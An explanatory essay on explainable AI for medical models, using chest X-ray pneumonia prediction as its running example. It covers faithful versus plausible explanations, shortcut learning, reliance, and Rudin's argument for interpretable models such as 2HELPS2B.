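# When a model's reasons must be checked before its output is trusted

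## Predictions, explanations and trust

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals, banks and carmakers use such models to suggest diagnoses, score credit and steer vehicles, but many of the most accurate ones are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. An explanation is an account, meant for a person, of why a model gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) work on producing explanations, and they disagree about when a doctor, an engineer or a court should insist on one. The terms of this disagreement are easiest to learn from a single example, a model that takes a chest X-ray and outputs "pneumonia, 0.87".

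### How the model arrives at 0.87

CheXNet (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a well-documented model of this kind. The team started with 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, each with labels for up to 14 diseases that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. They marked an image 1 if pneumonia was among its labels and 0 otherwise. They trained the model on 98,637 images, used another 6,351 to choose its best version, and held back 420 images of other patients for the final test.

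The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. CheXNet has 121 layers of these steps. They take an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and reduce it to a single number, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), then turns z into a value p between 0 and 1. For example, a z of 1.9 gives a p of 0.87.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far p is from an image's label. Leaving aside a correction for rare labels, the loss is −log p for an image with the pneumonia label and −log(1 − p) for an image without it. An output of 0.87 gives a loss of 0.14 in the first case and 2.04 in the second. After every batch of 16 images, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and over many batches the outputs move towards the labels. The network gets no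 description of what an infected lung looks like, so anything in the pixels that helps to predict the label can end up in the weights.

The 0.87, though usually called a probability, may not match the share of such images that are labelled pneumonia. To correct for rare labels, CheXNet multiplies the loss on each pneumonia image by the share of images without pneumonia, and the loss on every other image by the share with it. If one image in a hundred carries the label, a network that minimised this weighted loss perfectly would give 0.87 to a group of images of which only about 6 in 100 were labelled pneumonia. Developers can rescale outputs to match observed frequencies, but a reader can't tell from the number alone whether they have. It is also unclear what counts as a right answer. Four radiologists labelled the 420 test images, and the team scored each radiologist and CheXNet against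 all the others. On the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the radiologists averaged 0.387 and CheXNet reached 0.435.

Even a well-scaled output of 0.87 doesn't show how the network reached it. The network may have responded to a hazy patch in the lower left lung, or to a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Lettering in the corner of images from a hospital with many pneumonia patients could be such a shortcut. A black-box model is one that people cannot read to follow how it gets from input to output. Validation, which measures how well a model performs on cases outside its training data, may not distinguish between these two cases if the test images come from the same hospitals. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that the usual performance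 measures need only predictions and true labels. Anyone who also asks for an interpretation presumably wants something that those measures leave out.

### Three sources of reasons

The most direct way to get reasons is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read how it computes each output. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person can work through every step in reasonable time, given the input and the weights. An interpretable pneumonia model would use findings that staff had recorded rather than pixels, since a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and no single one means anything to a doctor. With invented weights, the score might start at −2.1 and add 1.5 for a hazy patch on the X-ray, 1.3 for fever and 1.2 for low blood oxygen. A patient with all three scores 1.9, which the sigmoid turns into 0.87, and that sum is the explanation. *A manifesto on explainability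 for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) lists decision trees and rule-based models, along with linear models, as commonly counted as interpretable. Size also matters, and Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Medical expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from rules acquired from specialists and could list the rules they had applied. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria causing an infection. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to see the rule behind a question it asked, and HOW to see what had established a fact.

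Nobody can read the weights of a network like CheXNet in this way, but developers can use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation after the model has given its output. A common type is the feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its share in the output; methods differ in how they compute the scores. For an image, the result is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. In the pneumonia case, it might highlight the lower left lung. Rajpurkar and colleagues published such heat maps with their results. Other post hoc methods look for a change to the input that would have changed the output, or retrieve past cases that the model treats as similar. Lipton points out that post hoc explanation doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because the model itself stays the same. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find it somewhat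 ironic that engineers respond to one complex system by adding a second.

A model can also write its reasons in words. Language models often produce step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before or with an answer, and some now accept images. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a model for radiology, described in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*. They recorded radiologists thinking aloud as they examined 100 X-rays region by region, typically for 7 to 12 minutes each. A language model then used the transcripts as examples to rewrite 100,000 hospital reports in the same manner, and the new model learned to imitate the rewritten reports.

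A second round of training then had the model make 16 attempts at each image and reinforced the higher-scoring ones. An attempt earned points for overlap between the abnormalities in its final answer and the labels, had to follow the right format, and lost points if its text was shorter than 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The team added the length rule because the model otherwise cut its reasoning short once it had the list of abnormalities right. The finished model scored an F1 of 0.444 on pneumonia, but on a different test set from CheXNet's, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Instead of just "pneumonia, 0.87", its reader gets a description of the airways, lungs, heart and bones, followed by a diagnosis.

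### One output or the whole model

A saliency map for one patient's X-ray is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that local explanations suit someone who must justify a specific decision, while global ones suit the search for bias or for scientific understanding. A hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on scanner lettering learns little from a single map and has to look at the model's behaviour over many images. A local explanation also reveals little beyond its own case, and Lipton warns that moving one pixel may produce a very different saliency map. The invented scoring model above is unusual because it serves both purposes, since the same four numbers apply to every patient.

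Both kinds of explanation are about the model, but they are easily mistaken for explanations of the world. Martens and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant, for whom "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are separate questions. Similarly, the reasons for the 0.87 may explain little about why the patient is ill, because a model can predict well from features that accompany a disease without causing it.

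### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it seems right to its reader, and faithful if it shows what the model actually used. Suppose a heat map highlights a hazy patch on a scan, but the network responded to the lettering on the image. The map is plausible because a radiologist would look at the patch too, but it is unfaithful. A map that highlighted the lettering would be faithful, though the radiologist would find it absurd.

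Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot establish its faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

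An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it misreports what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Readers would find the maps that highlight words more convincing and would make better decisions with the tool, although every map would be inaccurate about what the model used.

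The same distinction applies to reasons given in words. In Myronenko and colleagues' study, two radiologists read ten cases and rated the accuracy of the model's key observations at about 4.5 out of 5. The team calls the model's rationales faithful, but such ratings measure whether experts think the text fits the image. Neither the ratings nor the training score compared the text with the computation that produced the answer. Other models do worse even on fit with the image. According to work cited in *CXReasonAgent* (2026), large vision-language models often give plausible answers about chest X-rays without grounding them in evidence in the image.

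Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly and compare the explanation with them. Researchers use indirect tests, such as erasing the supposedly important parts of an input to see whether the output changes. The results can vary with the task and the model, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

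### Trust and reliance

A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 0.87" has to decide how to use that prediction. Research on such decisions separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. It is also unclear what trust in a model should mean. If it means confidence that the model performs well, Lipton reasons, then a sufficiently accurate model should be trusted and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means comfort with handing over control, then it matters which cases the model gets wrong, and a model that fails where people succeed may always benefit from supervision.

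Reliance is easier to pin down. Suppose that the hospital reads any output above 0.5 as "pneumonia" and anything else as "no pneumonia". The model's answer is then right or wrong, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. With invented figures for 100 patients:

| | Radiologist accepts the answer | Radiologist rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right (85)** | Appropriate reliance: 80 | Underreliance: 5 |
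| **Model is wrong (15)** | Overreliance: 6 | Appropriate rejection: 9 |

Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and here it leads to six misdiagnoses. Underreliance is rejecting the output when it is right, which leads to another five. Since the question has only two answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, so the radiologist and the model together get 80 + 9 = 89 cases right, compared with 85 for the model alone. If the radiologist alone would get 80, the pair achieves complementary performance, which means they do better together than either does alone. If the radiologist had accepted every output, the pair would have got 85 right, the same as the model alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that human–AI teams should aim for complementary performance, because a rational developer would deploy a team only if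 it adds something.

The table does not record what the radiologist thought before seeing the output. A radiologist who had already spotted the pneumonia is counted in the same cell as one whom the model persuaded. Raees and Papangelis therefore present an eight-row version that includes the person's first judgement. In 20 of their 22 experiments, participants made an initial decision before they saw the AI's advice.

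The number of possible answers also matters, because when there are more than two, a person who correctly rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a thought experiment in which two people sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI's help. Both follow the AI when it is right and reject its answer when it is wrong, yet one has an expected team accuracy of 82 percent and the other 55 percent. The difference can only come from what each person does after rejecting the AI's answer. Similarly, a radiologist who correctly rejects "pneumonia" may still have to decide between heart failure, a collapsed lung and a tumour.

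### Who wants reasons, and what for

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the readers of explanations into four groups, according to what they know and what they want to do. The expert user, here the radiologist, knows a great deal about lungs but little about neural networks, and has to decide whether to accept this output for this patient. A local explanation that is quick to understand helps with that decision, for instance by showing where to look again. But Combi and colleagues expect experienced users to want explanations less often than occasional users do, perhaps mainly for rare or unexpected results.

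The developer knows more about machine learning than medicine and wants to find and fix faults. Developers need faithful, detailed explanations above all, and global explanations are usually more useful to them than local ones. A developer who found that the network relied on scanner lettering could crop the images and retrain it. A regulator or auditor wants to know whether the system is fair, robust and within the rules, and so might ask for an account of how it behaves for different groups of patients, in a form that an inspector can check against a standard. The person affected, in this case the patient, may know little about medicine or machine learning but has to live with the result. Patients could use reasons to understand a treatment, contest it or ask for a second reading.

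The groups overlap, as when a developer audits a colleague's model, and other schemes divide them differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) cites one with a separate class for deployers, such as a hospital that uses the system. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for describing explanation methods, points out that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

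The readers of an explanation sometimes have conflicting interests. Martens and colleagues note that the detail a developer needs may overwhelm an end user, while a version simple enough for the end user may not meet a regulator's requirements. They also describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant the loan would have been approved with an income above $3,000. This shows the applicant what to change, but it also reveals the bank's threshold.

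## The argument for checking a model's reasons before trusting it

A model can do well on every test its developers set and still rely on something that will fail or do harm once people act on its outputs. Those who want reasons checked first argue that an expert can catch such a fault in time only by seeing the model's reasons. Their best-known example is a pneumonia study in which researchers gave up their most accurate model.

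### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings like the invented pneumonia score described earlier. Here, the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

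The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, without the treatment that had kept them alive. An ordinary test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that learned the pattern would have scored better.

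Nobody could read the neural networks to check whether they had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the team assumed they had. It knew several ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. The team rejected the networks because it could not know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

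Caruana and colleagues then returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features for each and a death rate of about 11 percent. They trained a readable model of a newer kind, which computes a risk score z as

z = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the score z, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The sigmoid function turns z into a probability of death. On 4,352 test patients, this model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two black-box methods.

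One of the readable model's 56 terms again linked asthma to a lower risk, but an expert could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. They also warn that the patterns in a readable model are still correlations, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which are dangerous.

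### Four premises

The reasoning behind the asthma case has four premises:

1. Some errors do not show in a model's output.
2. These errors leave a trace in the model's reasons.
3. The explanation shows the reasons that the model really used.
4. The reader can judge those reasons in the time available, and acts on that judgement.

If all four are true, checking the reasons catches errors that would otherwise get through, and skipping the check is hard to justify where such errors could kill someone. If one of them is false, the check may catch nothing and still reassure people.

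The asthma case meets these conditions unusually well. The researchers read the rule itself, so they did not have to wonder whether an explanation was faithful. They also knew a great deal about pneumonia and had no patient waiting for an answer. A doctor who gets a saliency map from a black-box model is in a weaker position. Tests have found some explanation methods unfaithful, and a busy doctor may miss the model's error even when the map is accurate.

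### Models that recognised the hospital

Chest X-rays provide some of the best evidence that a model can test well and still have a fault. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it across hospitals. Their 158,323 images came from CheXNet's own collection, supplied by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and from Mount Sinai Hospital (42,396 images) and a network in Indiana (3,807). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1 percent of the others. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

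Much of the 0.931 score had little to do with lungs. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, scored 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this, because a separate network that the team trained to recognise an image's source was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each source. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also contained enough information to identify the source.

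To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, but the share of cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from these two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
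| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's source predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from familiar hospitals, but it did no better on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Training and testing within a single hospital might not avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and a network could always identify which of the two a portable X-ray came from.

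A test at an outside hospital exposed the drop in performance, but such tests can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that had learned to spot the tube might score well at every hospital and then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

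DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pursued this point with the kind of model that researchers had published early in the pandemic. Those models had been trained on COVID-19 images from one source and other images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. To reproduce this setup, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites with the NIH collection, and trained networks with CheXNet's architecture. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset in which both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain.

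DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their apparent advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second.

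The team used explanations to find out why. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. Since a map alone doesn't prove what a network used, the researchers also edited the images. In one test they put the marker from a COVID-19 image on an image of a patient without the disease. The network's z rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which moves the output from about one in a million to almost one half. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about 4 had a larger effect.

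DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had travelled through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. A model could use either as a shortcut and still pass a test at a new hospital. They conclude that developers should treat explainable AI as a prerequisite for clinical use.

But their own check was an audit by specialists who had thousands of images and could alter them. Janizek says in an account of the work by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the problems become clear only over many X-rays. This is a stronger argument for giving explanations to developers and auditors than for showing a map beside each patient's scan. DeGrave adds that these models were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice, so the study is evidence of a risk but doesn't document harm to patients.

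Later studies have found the problem hard to remove, though not universal. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes models that still exploited the source of an image after researchers had cropped it to the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) states that shortcut learning is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and that more data does not necessarily help. It proposes checking the images before training, which could remove some shortcuts before there is a model to explain.

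### The husky and the wolf

Finding a model's shortcut protects people only if the person who sees it draws the right conclusion. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this with a deliberately bad model. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

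The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. They then saw the same ten images with explanations from LIME, a post hoc method. LIME hides patches of an image, records how the output changes and fits a weighted sum to the results. The explanation is the patches with the largest weights, which showed snow for the misclassified husky.

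Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

The change is large, but the experiment was small and favourable to the method. The students already knew what a spurious correlation was, and they saw two telling mistakes from the start. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations. The students also never saw a good model, so we can't tell from the result whether explanations help people tell good models from bad or just make them more suspicious.

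A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues partly answers that. It compared two versions of a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The original scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts, and a version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6 percent. On web pages from elsewhere, the original scored 57.3 percent and the cleaned version 69.0 percent, so anyone who relied on the first test would have picked the worse program. The original had relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, nearly all in the atheism class. People recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better program after looking at explanations from both.

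LIME can explain an image classification only in terms of patches of the image, a limit that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", no patch is responsible, because the colour is everywhere. The sharpness shortcut in COVIDx would be hard to see for the same reason. Some errors in a model's reasoning may therefore not appear in the kind of explanation people have chosen to check.

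### When explanation is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that a system can work without explanations if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include postal-code sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so in their view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

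Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need to check a model's reasons to what they call incompleteness in the statement of the problem. People want something from the system that they can't fully specify, so they can't train the system to achieve it or test whether it has. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and allow for it, but they can't do the same for the bias that an incomplete problem statement produces, because its size is unknown.

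They describe several ways this happens. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so safety tests are never complete. Fairness may be too abstract to write into a program, and the data may hold biases nobody thought to look for. An objective may leave out something important, as when a system aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways people can only settle case by case. A scientist who wants to understand something can't state in advance what that understanding would consist of.

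The pneumonia project fits this account closely. The hospital needed to know how likely a patient was to die if sent home, but the data recorded who had died under the care they received. Data on more patients would have made the estimates more precise, but they would still have been estimates of the risk under that care. Someone had to see the asthma rule and know how hospitals treat asthma to notice the mismatch.

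Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation only one way to make such gaps visible. They also expect users' needs to vary with the time available. Users at the bedside have little time, while someone looking for discrimination may have hours.

The exemption for well-validated systems is still hard to apply, because somebody has to judge when validation is sufficient. An AUC of 0.931 on tens of thousands of unseen X-rays would have looked sufficient to many people.

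### The defence from medicine

The argument has met the most resistance in medicine. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) answer seven criticisms, including that explanation methods are unreliable, that users misread the explanations, and that clinical trials are a better way to judge a medical tool. They concede much of this. On misreading, they reply that researchers also misuse p-values, which is a reason to train people better rather than to give up significance testing.

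The most useful reply from Cinà and colleagues is that explanations can help with single patients when each input has a clear meaning, as in health records. A doctor who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible and report it if it isn't, and such reports may uncover a fault that affects many patients. Critics had argued that explanations can help people study a model as a whole, but that a user looking at one case often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense. Cinà and colleagues think this applies mostly to images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

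*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) presents both sides and gives an example of how this could work. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A clinician who knows nothing about machine learning can see why that clue works and that it would mislead if visiting habits changed.

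Cinà and colleagues agree that thorough evaluation in trials should be the default, but they want explanations as well. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated, so it makes sense to reject bad models beforehand. Cinà and colleagues assert, without giving figures, that developers already discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. If this is true, published studies understate how much checking the reasons achieves, since most of the models it stopped were never published.

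Critics also point out that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine demands more understanding of some tools than of others, and lets only specialists operate radiography machines. They add that AI can be biased against particular groups of patients and can become less reliable when the input data change. They think these risks justify closer oversight than usual.

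Their final proposal is fairly modest. They want guidelines to allow explanation techniques without prescribing any, and they want developers to justify their choice. Software that speeds up scan reconstruction might need no explanation, while a tool that predicts complications might need one if the doctor has to discuss the risks with the patient.

Abgrall and colleagues also ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions that rest on a model they don't fully understand. This argument for checking applies regardless of how many faults a check would catch. The problem is smallest when doctors can verify the output themselves, as when software marks a possible tumour and the radiologist looks at the spot. But if the radiologist sees nothing there, they have to decide whether to overrule the software without knowing what it responded to.

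## The argument for using only models simple enough to read

A doctor who receives a saliency map along with a prediction could be misled by either the model or the map. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that hospitals and courts shouldn't accept this arrangement when a decision has serious consequences. She agrees that people need to see a model's reasons, but wants those reasons to come from an interpretable model, whose own arithmetic is the explanation.

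### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Many post hoc explanations are models that developers fit to a black-box model's outputs. Rudin argues that if such an explanation matched the black-box model on every input, it could replace that model, so an explanation of a model people still need must be wrong about some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a reader looking at a single case can't tell whether the explanation is wrong there.

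This reasoning applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "without the lettering, the output would have dropped below 0.5", can be true of one X-ray without reproducing the model. Rudin objects that narrower explanations leave out too much. In one example, a saliency map shows which pixels mattered for labelling a photograph "Siberian husky" but not what the network did with them, and the map for labelling it "transverse flute" looks essentially the same.

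An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and its formula is secret. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores, found that race counted in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race to imitate a score that doesn't have race as an input.

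Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a learning program found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the answers, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see that the rules leave out how serious the current charge is, and allow for that. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

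COMPAS is weaker evidence against complicated models, because its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Rudin calls it a black box because it is secret. The comparison still shows that a court can pay for a secret score without getting better predictions.

### Reading curves and adding up points

The pneumonia model in which researchers could see and delete the asthma pattern is a generalised additive model. It calculates its score z by adding up values from curves for single features and from pairwise terms, which each combine two features. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes each curve as a lookup table. To read the curve for age, a doctor finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis and takes the height of the curve there. A height of 0.7 adds 0.7 to z, which about doubles the odds of the outcome, and a height below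 zero lowers them. If age appears in no pairwise term, this holds whatever the patient's other values are. A pairwise term is drawn as a map with one feature along each side, and might show that fever raises the risk more in older patients. To explain one prediction, the software looks up every term for that patient and sorts the terms by size.

A model can have this form and still be hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) observes that the pairwise maps learned by common software often have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, which nobody can check against medical knowledge. Koike's alternative forces each map into the shape of a single lopsided hill. On six tabular benchmarks, this version was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairwise maps, so the irregular detail had added only a little accuracy.

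Point scores are simpler still. Critically ill patients can have seizures without outward signs, so doctors look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used 5,427 recordings from three hospitals to build a score called 2HELPS2B:

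| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or repeating discharges on both sides independently | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |

Suppose a patient had a seizure last year (1 point), and the EEG shows discharges over the left side of the brain (1 point) that repeat 2.5 times a second (1 point). The total is 3, and the published risk of a seizure at that score is 50 percent. The published risks follow the sigmoid with z equal to the total minus 3, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the recording later shows brief rhythmic bursts (2 points), the total rises to 5 and the risk to 88 percent. The doctor can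 work out the risk without a computer and see which finding changed it.

A program chose the findings and their points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe the method, which searches for whole-number points that minimise

average loss + λ × (number of findings with points)

The loss is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened, and λ is the penalty for each additional finding. The team allowed at most six findings in 2HELPS2B. A more conventional regression under the same limits ranked patients equally well, with an AUC of 0.821 against 0.819 for the new method, but its predicted risks were off by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the new method.

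Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then checked the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

| Points | Predicted risk | Seizures in the original data | Seizures in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

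The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.804. The score understates the risk at two points in both groups, but users can see this and correct for it. The team also worked out how long to keep recording, based on the score after the first hour. One hour is enough for patients with 0 points and no earlier clinical seizure, while those with 1 point need 12 hours and those with 2 or more need at least 24. Researchers are still trying the score in new settings. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 670 routine recordings.

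2HELPS2B is easy to read partly because its inputs are findings that trained people have already extracted from the EEG. Developers would normally use a neural network for that step, which includes recognising a periodic discharge in a noisy trace.

### Networks that compare and networks that name

Nobody can write a point score for pixels, so Rudin proposes a different standard for images. When bird experts explain an identification, they point to parts of the picture and say what each one resembles. Rudin's colleagues built networks that do something similar by adding a prototype layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer picks out patches of the training photographs that are typical of each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and the network learns a measure of similarity between patches. Given a new photograph, the network finds the patches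 most similar to its prototypes, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total.

The similarities are part of the computation, so the explanation is faithful in a way that a saliency map may not be. But the network computes each similarity from features learned by its earlier layers, which nobody can read. Two patches that both look like heads to a person may score as similar because they share a colour, texture or degree of blur. Rudin is suitably careful in the sparrow's caption, writing that one prototype "seems to be comparing" heads. With X-rays, a prototype might show a hazy patch of lung when the match depends on image sharpness, a known shortcut in one COVID-19 collection. The doctor would have no reason to object, because the comparison would look sensible.

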